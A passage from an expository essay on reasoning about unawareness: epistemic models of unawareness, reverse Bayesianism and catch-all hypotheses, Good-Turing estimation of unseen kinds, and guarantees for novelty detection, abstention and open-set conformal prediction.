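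Since K(E) is a set of states, it is also an event, so K can apply to it. If ¬ means "not", ¬K(E) is the event that the person doesn't know E, and K(¬K(E)) is the event that they know they don't know it. In the simplest version of the model, people who don't know something always know that they don't. This doesn't fit the client, who doesn't know about the regulations and doesn't know that he doesn't. Several theorists therefore hoped to represent unawareness by relaxing the model just enough to allow this double ignorance.

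Dekel and colleagues tested the idea with an example about Sherlock Holmes's friend Dr Watson. If a man breaks into a house at night, the dog barks (state a). If a dog breaks in, the cat howls (state b). If nothing breaks in, both animals stay quiet (state c). Watson understands a bark or a howl, but he doesn't realise that silence rules out a break-in, so on a quiet night he considers all three states possible. He then doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he considers state a possible, and in state a he would know.

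So far Watson looks unaware of the human intruder. Suppose that being unaware of an event means not knowing it, not knowing that one doesn't know it, and so on at every level. Watson is then unaware of {a} only in state c, so "Watson is unaware of {a}" is the event {c}. But he is aware of {c}, because in every state he knows that he doesn't know {c}. On a quiet night, therefore, Watson is unaware of the intruder but aware of this unawareness, which makes no sense.

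### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They wrote U(E) for the set of states at which a person is unaware of E. They didn't define U any further, and only required it to satisfy some conditions:

- *Plausibility*: someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- *KU introspection*: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event E. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅, the empty set.
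- *AU introspection*: someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- *Necessitation*: everyone always knows whatever is true in every state. In symbols, K(Ω) = Ω.

KU introspection still lets people suspect that they have missed something, as long as they don't know what it is.

Now take any state at which a person is unaware of E. By AU introspection, the person is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that they don't know that they don't know U(E). But by KU introspection nobody ever knows U(E), so "the person doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω. The person therefore doesn't know Ω. Necessitation says that everyone always knows Ω, so there can be no such state. In one line,

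U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

A person who meets all four conditions is unaware of nothing.

Replacing necessitation with another standard assumption, *monotonicity*, hardly helps. Monotonicity means that anyone who knows an event also knows everything that follows from it. Every event lies inside Ω, so a person who doesn't know Ω, such as someone unaware of the driveway regulations, can't know any event.

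An economist could give up both assumptions. Dekel and colleagues built a three-state model that does so and allows some unawareness. But at one state the person knows "a or c" and doesn't know "a, b or c", which follows from it. The paper rules this model out with a milder condition, that anyone who is aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. If this condition is added to the first three, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

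*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) defends the standard model by arguing that an unaware agent's knowledge has to violate necessitation, so critics can't use necessitation as a premise. It proposes a revised version of necessitation that allows for unawareness. Rathke seems right that unawareness violates necessitation, since the other three conditions already imply that an unaware person doesn't know Ω. But the three-state model shows how strange knowledge can become without necessitation, so the defense depends heavily on the revised version.

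Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that an event is just a set of states. "The client doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state, and so is "it will rain or it won't", so the model treats them as the same event. But the client can easily know the second without ever having thought of the first. The second assumption is that each state makes every statement true or false, including statements the person has never considered. The same states have to describe the world as the economist sees it and as the client sees it.

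### State spaces of different richness

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) replaces the single set of states with a *lattice* of separate state spaces, ordered by how much their states describe. Suppose the only facts that matter to the house contract are whether it will rain during construction and whether the regulations forbid the driveway. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. Below it, one two-state space describes only the rain and another describes only the regulations. The lowest space has a single state that mentions neither.

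The true state belongs to the richest space, but the client considers possible only states from the space that covers only rain. Those states don't describe regulations, so "the regulations forbid the driveway" is neither true nor false in them. The client is therefore unaware of that proposition, though he can know a good deal about the rain.

This also blocks the proof. In a lattice, the opposite of an event includes only states rich enough to express the event. "The client doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulations" is now true in every state that describes the regulations, but not in states that describe only rain. It is therefore a different event from "it will rain or it won't", so the client can fail to know it and still know every trivial truth about the weather.

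Dekel and colleagues had outlined a similar fix, with one set of states for the world and another for the person's view of it. The lattice can also represent several people who are unaware of different things. For example, a builder who knows the regulations can see that the client has not thought of them and offer a contract that exploits this.

Fauriat argues that nobody can establish from inside a frame that the frame is adequate. The lattice doesn't refute this, because someone who isn't limited to the client's view has to write down the richest space. An economist who knows about the regulations can do that for the client, but nobody can include the possibilities that they have missed themselves.

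### Keeping the old ratios

The lattice describes unawareness at one moment. Another line of work asks what people should believe after a new possibility occurs to them. The ordinary Bayesian rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, gives no answer. On learning that A is true, a person's new probability for B is

P(A and B) ÷ P(A).

Conditioning on A removes the possibilities that conflict with A and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It can't add a possibility or raise a probability from zero because, like the adversary behind CVaR, it only rescales existing probabilities.

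In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper published in a journal in 2013, Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that when a new possibility turns up, the old ones should keep their probabilities in the same ratio to each other. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version of this rule, which he illustrates with a horse race in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022). You believe that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can run, and you have studied both carefully. At the last minute you hear that a third horse, which you know nothing about, has entered.

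Suppose you had given Speedy a 0.6 chance of winning and Steady 0.4, and you now give the newcomer 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to the old horses in the ratio 6 to 4, so Speedy gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and Steady gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the newcomer then drops out, conditionalisation restores the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism".

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about choices. If two bets differ only in what they pay in the old states, discovering new states shouldn't change which bet you prefer. Suppose you value each pound equally. Before the discovery, a bet paying £40 if Speedy wins and a bet paying £60 if Steady wins were each worth £24 to you. Afterwards, each is worth £21.60, so you are still indifferent. If you had taken the newcomer's 0.1 probability entirely from Speedy, the bets would be worth £20 and £24, and you would now prefer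 the bet on Steady without good reason.

They also explain where new states come from. In their model, a state specifies what every available action would lead to. A traveller who can sail to India by either of two routes, and thinks each voyage will end in arrival or shipwreck, has 2 × 2 = 4 states to consider. If the traveller learns of a third outcome, there are 3 × 3 = 9. They note that Columbus could not have counted finding a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. A third route with the original two outcomes would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what happens on the new route. The old probability ratios then hold between these pairs of states.

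A third kind of discovery links things people already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had not conceived that the bowls helped spread it. In the model, a state that had zero probability now has a positive probability, and the probabilities of the other states again keep their ratios. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the model so that a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible.

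Keeping the ratio of 6 to 4 doesn't determine the newcomer's probability, which you could have set at 0.01 or 0.5 instead of 0.1. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event, but they argue that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap because it doesn't explain where the initial probabilities come from. In both theories, an observer can work out a person's probabilities from the bets the person accepts.

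This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is little help to someone planning ahead. A Bayesian has probabilities before any evidence arrives. Here, the 0.1 exists only after you have heard about the third horse, so it can't have influenced any earlier bet.

### Expecting the unexpected

In the original theory, people believe at every stage that they have thought of everything, however often they have been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) removed this flaw by adding an outcome that means "none of the above". The traveller with two routes and two known outcomes now has nine states from the start. Four are fully described, and the other five include "none of the above" for at least one route.

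The traveller can bet on an outcome they can't name. A bet that pays out if the voyage ends in neither arrival nor shipwreck is clear enough to settle, so the odds the traveller accepts reveal the probability they assign to an unforeseen outcome. Karni and Vierø require that people be able to describe and settle every bet in the language they have now.

After a discovery, the theory has two rules. The fully described states keep their ratios to each other, and so do the partly described ones, after allowing for how they split. No rule fixes the ratio between the two groups. Take a traveller with only the western route, who gives 0.54 to arrival, 0.36 to shipwreck and 0.1 to "none of the above", and who then learns that the voyage may end at an unknown continent. Each of these revisions obeys the theory:

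| Outcome | Before | After, feeling less ignorant | After, feeling more ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Shipwreck | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| New continent | – | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| None of the above | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Karni and Vierø think both reactions can be sensible. When explorers found an unknown region of the Earth, fewer were left to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. The theory can represent either attitude, but the traveller can't use it to work out which one fits the case.

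It also attaches a value to the unknown outcome. Suppose that arrival is worth 1 to the traveller and shipwreck 0. The familiar route ends in arrival with probability 0.9 and otherwise in shipwreck, so it is worth 0.9. The western route has probabilities of 0.6 for arrival, 0.2 for shipwreck and 0.2 for something unforeseen. If the unforeseen outcome has value u, the western route is worth 0.6 + 0.2u. This is more than 0.9 only if u is above 1.5, so a traveller who sails west must value the unforeseen outcome more than 1.5 times as much as reaching India.

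This gives a clear meaning to the two numbers the designer had to invent for a hidden flaw. The probability of 0.01 measures the designer's own willingness to bet on surprises, and the return of −100 measures their attitude towards them. Karni and Vierø describe a low u as expressing fear and a high u as expressing excitement. But a single u has to cover everything from a new continent to syphilis, which they list as another consequence of Columbus's voyages, and it may be far from the value of what actually happens.

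### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science call an option such as "none of the above" a *catch-all*. Abner Shimony was an early advocate of catch-alls in 1970, and several others have since used versions of them to leave room for theories that no scientist has yet formulated. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, review these proposals and doubt that they work. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities in order to subtract the known ones, and an unaware person has no access to that set. They accept that people can give a probability to something vague, but reject the claim that a rational person must always include a catch-all.

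By contrast, de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that catch-alls are not defective and that orthodox Bayesianism copes well with growing awareness. On this view, becoming aware of something only divides a possibility that was already there. The third horse would have been part of "some other result" all along, and its 0.1 would come out of the probability you had given to that result.

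Even if a catch-all makes sense, its probability is hard to update. Suppose that a doctor assigns probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 to two diseases and 0.1 to "something else". A test then comes back positive, as it does for 20 per cent of patients with either disease. To revise the 0.1, Bayes' rule needs the probability of a positive test if the patient has something else. If that probability is 0.1, the catch-all falls to about 0.05. If it is 0.9, the catch-all rises to 0.33. The doctor can't work out which value is closer without knowing what the "something else" is.

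### Tenants, coins and surprise parties

The rule about ratios also has problems. Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner claimed to be working late that evening. The person concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes the affair less likely relative to the friendship, so the old ratio should change.

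In their other everyday case, a cinema may be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the film's language may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and will have chosen easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before, although you have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

Defenders of the rule can answer that each case contains two steps. You first become aware of the party, which doesn't change the old ratio, and you then draw an inference from it, which does. Bradley gives this answer and wants to model the inference separately. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing that would count as learning happens between the two. Both sides agree on what you should end up believing, so the dispute is partly about how to describe the change in belief.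 But if any later inference may change the ratios, the rule constrains final beliefs very little.

Two examples in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) are harder to answer. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. It then occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You assign 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that all ten-pence coins have a lion on the tails side. You then learn that some have Stonehenge there instead.

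At the start, "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" have the same probability, as do "tails" and "lion". If every ratio must stay fixed, each pair has to remain equal, so the new possibilities, the other tenant and Stonehenge, must both get probability zero. The rule would then require you to give zero probability to any new possibility you become aware of.

Some of the ratios therefore have to change, but different ones in each case. If each newcomer gets 0.1, the natural results are these:

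| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| After, in the flat | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| After, with the coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Another possible singer in the flat takes some probability from both of the old ones, but another possible design for the tails side doesn't make a fair coin less likely to land on heads. Steele and Stefánsson suggested applying the rule only to pairs of possibilities on which the new one has no evidential bearing. Mahtani shows that this restricted rule works for the flat but not for the coin, where it lowers the probability of heads to 0.45. Because the two cases have the same formal structure, no rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations can get both right.

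Mahtani concludes that you must have had some attitude to the new possibility before you consciously thought of it. If you discovered that the singer really was another tenant, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished in a small flat where you had stayed many times. The possibility had not occurred to you in either case, so the difference must come from something already in your mind, such as a disposition to bet on it at certain odds if asked.

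Bradley accepts the counterexamples but rejects this explanation. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with q. They would then bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but that disposition gives them no reason to believe to degree 0.5 that quetzals can fly. Mahtani's account is more convincing for tenants, about whom everyone knows something, than for quetzals, and Mahtani doesn't try to extend it to radically new concepts, where a planner most needs help. Bradley's example is that no ancient Egyptian could have had an opinion on which smartphone has the longest battery life.

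Bradley prefers a solution from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Before applying the rule, you have to decide which of your new possibilities corresponds to each old one. In the flat, the old "tenant" becomes "Bob", and the other tenant is an addition. With the coin, the old "tails" becomes "lion or Stonehenge". The rule then gives the right answer in both cases. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) develops this into a two-stage theory, in which people first revise the set of possibilities and then extend their probabilities to it.

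This saves the rule but moves the difficulty into the first stage. You match the possibilities correctly only because you know how coins and shared flats work. Bradley admits that the theory still needs to explain when one way of matching is better than another.

Other arguments don't settle the matter either. Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, applied the standard arguments for conditionalisation to growing awareness. They all support the same rule for responding to new evidence, but they support different rules when awareness grows.

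### Two consistent planners

These theories leave much open, as the earlier choice between policies A and B shows. Against an adversary with a budget of 10, A had a worst-case mean of 0, while B seemed to always return 6. Suppose one planner sets aside a probability of 0.01 for an unknown flaw in B that would return −100, and another sets aside 0.001. B's worst-case mean is then −4.6 for the first planner and 4.94 for the second, so the first chooses A and the second chooses B.

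The axioms of Karni and Vierø describe people who maximise expected utility, so they don't cover this way of choosing against an adversary. But either planner's probabilities are compatible with the theory. If somebody later identifies the flaw, each planner can use the theory to adjust their other probabilities consistently. They can't use it beforehand to work out what the flaw is, or which of them has set aside the better amount. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of a catch-all on how often a person's awareness has proved too limited in the past. A planner who does this needs a record of past surprises and some reason to think that future ones will be about as frequent.

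## Statistical estimates of what has not been seen

Grant and Quiggin's idea of basing the probability of a surprise on past surprises has a precise counterpart in statistics. Suppose an entomologist nets 1,000 insects in a stream and sorts them by species. Some species turn up hundreds of times and others only once. From these counts the entomologist can estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a species not yet seen. Statisticians call this chance the *missing mass*, the total probability of every kind not yet observed.

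### Counting singletons

Let n be the number of observations and N₁ the number of *singletons*, the kinds that appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is

N₁ ÷ n.

If 30 species have a single specimen each among the 1,000 insects, the estimate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 per cent.

We can see why this works by setting aside each insect in turn and looking for its species among the other 999. The species will be missing only if the insect is a singleton, so 30 of the 1,000 insects would have surprised anyone who had seen only the others. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses this leave-one-out argument and extends the estimate to measurements that don't fall into ready-made kinds.

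The algebra gives the same result. A species with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over all species.

The same species is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of N₁ ÷ n is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The exponents differ by one because leaving out an insect gives the chance of a surprise after n − 1 draws instead of n. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that this makes the estimate too high by at most 1/n on average, or a tenth of a percentage point here.

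The method came from Alan Turing's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. The machine's users picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order, and they tended to land on the same entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing had a sample of used entries and wanted to know how likely it was that the current one had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

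The estimate doesn't require a list of possible species, or even their number, but it does assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a sample netted in April may be a poor guide to October. Someone must also be able to tell that a specimen is new. The insect classifier can't do this, because it puts every specimen into one of its 54 groups. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the specimens. An entomologist who sorts by family will usually find fewer singletons than one who sorts by species. Both estimates are valid, because one is about unseen families and the other is about unseen species.

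The same count has uses outside biology. For example, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies it to facts that appear only once in a language model's training data.

### How far off the estimate can be

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire proved that, whatever the distribution, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

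missing mass ≤ N₁ ÷ n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) ÷ n).

For 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) and n = 1,000, the added term is about 4.56 × 0.064 = 0.29. The entomologist who estimated 3 per cent can therefore guarantee only that the missing mass is below about 32 per cent. Reducing the added term to one percentage point would take about 850,000 insects.

The actual error is usually much smaller than this. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that, for the least favourable distribution, the Good–Turing estimate has a mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. At n = 1,000, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The paper also shows that no method can have a worst-case mean squared error below 1/(4n), which is a typical error of about 1.6 points at the same n. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a tighter high-probability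 bound and uses the estimate to choose which of several sources to sample next for something new. So 3 per cent is a sensible best guess for the entomologist, but a thousand observations are too few for a strong guarantee.

An error that is small in percentage points may also be large in practice. A kind with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the sample also contains no singletons, the estimate of the missing mass is zero. That error of a hundredth of a percentage point hardly matters for counting insects, but it matters a great deal if the missing kind is a fatal accident. This is one reason it takes so much driving to show that a driverless car is safe.

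### Missing records in a database

Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, used singletons to correct database totals. They call a record missing from every source an "unknown unknown", which is narrower than an unmodelled unknown. The designers of a company database know what a company is and have a column for its employees, but they don't know which companies they have missed.

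To estimate total employment in the US technology industry, the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to name US technology companies and give their numbers of employees. Adding up the employees of the named companies gives too low a figure, so the correction requires estimating how many companies are missing and how large they are.

Suppose 500 answers include 200 different companies, 50 of which appear only once. The missing mass is about 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1, so the known companies cover about 0.9 of the probability. If people were equally likely to name any company, there would be about 222 companies in all (200 ÷ 0.9), and 22 would be missing. Chung and colleagues add a term to account for some companies being better known than others.

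The simplest way to estimate the number of employees at the 22 missing companies is to multiply 22 by the average size of the known companies. But people think of large companies first, so the missing ones are probably smaller. One alternative uses the average size of the singletons, the companies that only one person named, since they are more like the companies that nobody named. The method that did best on most of the real data divides the companies into size ranges and makes a separate correction for each. It splits a range only if that reduces the total correction.

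After 500 answers, which cost about $50, this method estimated 4.05 million employees. A Pew Research Center report gave 3.95 million, about 2.5 per cent less. The two simpler corrections produced estimates that were far too high.

The methods did worse in other tests. When the researchers asked for the economic output of each US state, one worker supplied almost all the early answers. A worker names each state only once, so the data were full of singletons, and most methods greatly overestimated what was missing. A method that simulated the contributions of individual workers was more accurate. In simulated databases where rare records could hold large values, every method underestimated the total. Chung and colleagues say they can't predict "black swans" and advise using the estimates only when the known records cover more than 40 per cent of the total probability.

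They also quote Good's warning that one can usually give only a lower bound on the number of species, because there may always be a great many extremely rare ones. A missing mass of 3 per cent could consist of 30 species with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, or 30,000 with a probability of 1 in a million each. The designer of an insect classifier can therefore estimate how often new species will appear, but not how many species to add to the classifier.

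### Catching a chosen share of the novel items

Knowing how often new species arrive doesn't help the classifier recognise one. A detector can reject any input whose anomaly score A(x) is above a threshold t. The designer can easily set t to limit false alarms, because there are plenty of known insects to score, but limiting the number of novel insects the detector misses looks impossible without any labelled examples of them.

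Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to do it with two sets of data. (Dietterich is one of the co-authors.) The first is a clean set that contains only known groups. The second is an unlabelled set from the place of use, such as a fresh netful from the stream, in which an unknown few of the specimens are novel. Let α be the fraction that are novel. Let F₀(t) be the share of known insects that score at or below t, Fₐ(t) the share of novel insects that do, and Fₘ(t) the share of the whole mixed set. Then

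Fₘ(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αFₐ(t).

The designer can measure F₀ on the clean set and Fₘ on the mixed one. If α is known too, the only unknown left is Fₐ:

Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] ÷ α.

Suppose the netful holds 10,000 insects and α is 0.1, so 1,000 are novel. At some threshold t, F₀(t) = 0.80 and Fₘ(t) = 0.725. Then 7,250 insects score at or below t. Known insects should account for 7,200 of these (80 per cent of 9,000), which leaves 50 novel ones. So Fₐ(t) is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the novel insects, though nobody has labelled any of them. It also raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the known insects, so 1,800 of its 2,750 alarms are false.

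The algorithm looks for the highest threshold at which the estimated Fₐ is at most the miss rate the designer will accept. With enough data, the guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector gives more false alarms.

Dividing by α makes the method hungry for data. If the designer had measured Fₘ(t) as 0.730 instead of 0.725, the estimated miss rate would have been 10 per cent instead of 5, because dividing by 0.1 multiplies every error by ten. Liu and colleagues prove that the method catches at least 1 − q − ε of the novel items, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of the two sets contains more than

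½ × ln[2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

items. Here q is the miss rate that the designer asks for and ε is an allowance for sampling error. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ at 0.05, each set needs about 315,000 items. If only 1 per cent of the insects are novel, each needs about 35 million.

In simulations, the method needed far less data than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues set a target of catching 98 per cent of novel items. With 10,000 items in each set and α = 0.1, the method caught 97.5 per cent on average, a result the theorem would guarantee only with about 860,000 items. The method did badly on small samples, though. With 100 items and α = 0.01, which means one item in the set is novel, it caught only 71 per cent.

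They also tested the method on standard benchmark data, treating some classes as novel and aiming to detect 95 per cent of the examples from those classes. The method came very close to this target on the larger datasets. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent on six of the datasets and were higher on images.

#### What the designer must know about α

The designer needs only an upper bound on α, provided that novel items tend to score higher than known ones. But a loose bound causes more false alarms. If the designer in the earlier example had assumed α = 0.11, the estimated miss rate at the same threshold would have been about 12 per cent instead of 5, and the algorithm would have lowered the threshold to compensate. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.002 to 0.01, they caught 1 to 5 percentage points more of the novel items, but the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

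The guarantee needs an upper bound on α, which the scores alone can't supply. In the example, α = 0.2 fits the two measurements just as well as α = 0.1, but it implies that the detector misses 42.5 per cent of the novel insects. The measurements do rule out any α below about 0.094, since Fₐ(t) would then be negative. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that α is not identifiable in general, but that a lower bound on it can be estimated under reasonable assumptions.

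A designer can estimate α, the proportion of novel items, by having an expert inspect a random sample. If an entomologist finds 40 novel insects among 400, α is about 0.1, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This is feasible for streams, where experts already have a good idea of what lives. It is much harder where novel items are rare, because the expert may inspect thousands of items and find none that are novel.

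The guarantee also covers only novel items from the same distribution as those already in the mixed set. The fraction α can change later, but the kinds of novelty must stay the same. If a barge brings in a foreign species next year, the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to it. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose novel items that the detector misses.

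### When detection cannot be learned

Most detectors must be built from examples of known things alone, yet separate those from whatever else arrives. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It uses the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a method must, with high probability, get close to the best achievable error once it has enough data. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024), proves several impossibility theorems, but also finds that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

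The simplest obstacle is overlap between known and novel inputs. If a novel stonefly looks exactly like a known one in every photograph, no detector can separate them without error. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even when known and novel inputs never overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work.

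Any finite sample is consistent with many possible worlds. Suppose every input is a single number, and the training data contain 1,000 known examples between 0 and 1. In one possible world, every number in that range is known, while in another, only certain points are known and novel inputs lie in the gaps. The examples could come from either world, so the learner can't determine from them whether a new value that falls between them is known or novel.

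Detection becomes possible if the designer can assume more. Suppose that every novel input lies more than some distance g from every known one. Then anything within g of a training example must be known. A detector that accepts those inputs and rejects all others will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri work through several assumptions of this kind:

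| Assumption | Can a method succeed with enough data? | Can the designer fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and novel inputs don't overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of more than g separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and either the known or the novel inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
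| They don't overlap, and the known region has no holes or dents | Not with two or more measurements per input | No |
| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work reasonably well because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap. How well the detectors work has to be measured by testing. A designer can't confirm the gap from known examples alone, because it depends partly on things nobody has seen. It also depends on the measurements, since two insects that look very different in colour photographs may look identical in black-and-white ones.

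These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues' guarantee, because their method uses a mixed set that includes unlabelled novel items. In the impossibility theorems, the learner must choose a rule before it sees any novel items.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

A system can also be allowed to decline to answer. For such systems, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations* that holds for any test inputs, including those chosen by an adversary who knows everything about the system. Earlier work had limited the adversary to small changes, such as slight alterations to a photograph.

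In return, the learner may abstain, and it sees all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both. Before this work, there were no guarantees even for very simple rules, such as "positive if the measurement lies in a certain interval".

That rule shows why access to the test batch helps. Suppose the training data are 1,000 negative examples spread between 0 and 10, with no positives. The positive interval may lie in any gap between them, so a learner that must choose in advance where to abstain would have to abstain in every gap, which means on almost every input. If an adversary then puts 500 test inputs into the positive interval, a learner with access to the batch can detect that they are crowded into one gap and abstain only there.

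*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) states the guarantee in symbols. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs, Q the distribution of the test inputs, and n the number of examples. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the set of possible rules, which measures how flexible they are: it is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. The learner then answers wrongly on a share of inputs from Q of the order of

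√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors,

and abstains on at most a small share ε of future inputs from P. To halve the errors, the designer needs roughly four times as much data.

The learner can therefore stay accurate on strange inputs without becoming uselessly cautious on ordinary ones. But the theorem sets no fixed limit on how often the learner abstains on Q, so if all the test inputs are strange, it may abstain on all of them. A moving car also can't wait for a batch of future camera images before acting.

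The basic guarantee also assumes that one of the possible rules gives the right label for every input. It therefore covers an unusual cat but not a teapot, which has no correct label in a cat-or-dog system. The learner may still abstain on the teapot if the training data contained nothing near it.

### Prediction sets with room for the unseen

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a single one, such as "stonefly or mayfly", and guarantees that the right label is in the set with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. The designer keeps back some labelled examples and scores how unusual each one looks with its correct label. For a new input, the method tries each label in turn and computes

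(1 + the number of kept examples that look at least as unusual) ÷ (1 + the number of kept examples).

The method puts the label in the set if the result is above 0.1. With 999 kept examples, a label that looks more unusual than all but 49 of them gets 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05, so the method leaves it out. The guarantee requires only that the data be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, so the new example is as likely as any other to be the strangest.

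Standard conformal classification considers only the labels in the data, so it always fails when a new input has an unseen label. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that its success rate can't exceed 1 minus the probability of an unseen label. In one of their examples, half of all new inputs have unseen labels, so a method designed to be right 90 per cent of the time is right at most half the time.

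They fix this by adding a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet observed. A set that always contained the joker would be safe but not very informative, so they use singletons to decide when to leave it out. They compute

(N₁ + 1) ÷ (n + 1),

which is nearly the Good–Turing estimate, and omit the joker if the result is no higher than the share of errors set aside for this purpose. Suppose the designer accepts 10 per cent errors in all, and sets aside 4 per cent for missing jokers and 6 per cent for ordinary mistakes. With 30 singletons in 1,000 examples, the formula gives 0.031, so every set can do without the joker. With 100 singletons, it gives 0.101, so every set needs one.

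A refinement makes the decision separately for each input. It counts only the singletons that look at least as familiar as the new input, meaning at least as similar to the examples whose labels appear two or more times. If only 20 of the 100 singletons look at least as familiar as a new photograph, the formula gives 21 ÷ 1,001 = 0.021, and the method leaves the joker out.

Xie and colleagues tested this on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80 per cent. The standard method fell short when it had few photographs to learn from and many faces were therefore new. The method with the joker reached the target at every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000. In these tests they used the data to choose how to divide the allowance for errors, which worked well, but their proof doesn't cover it.

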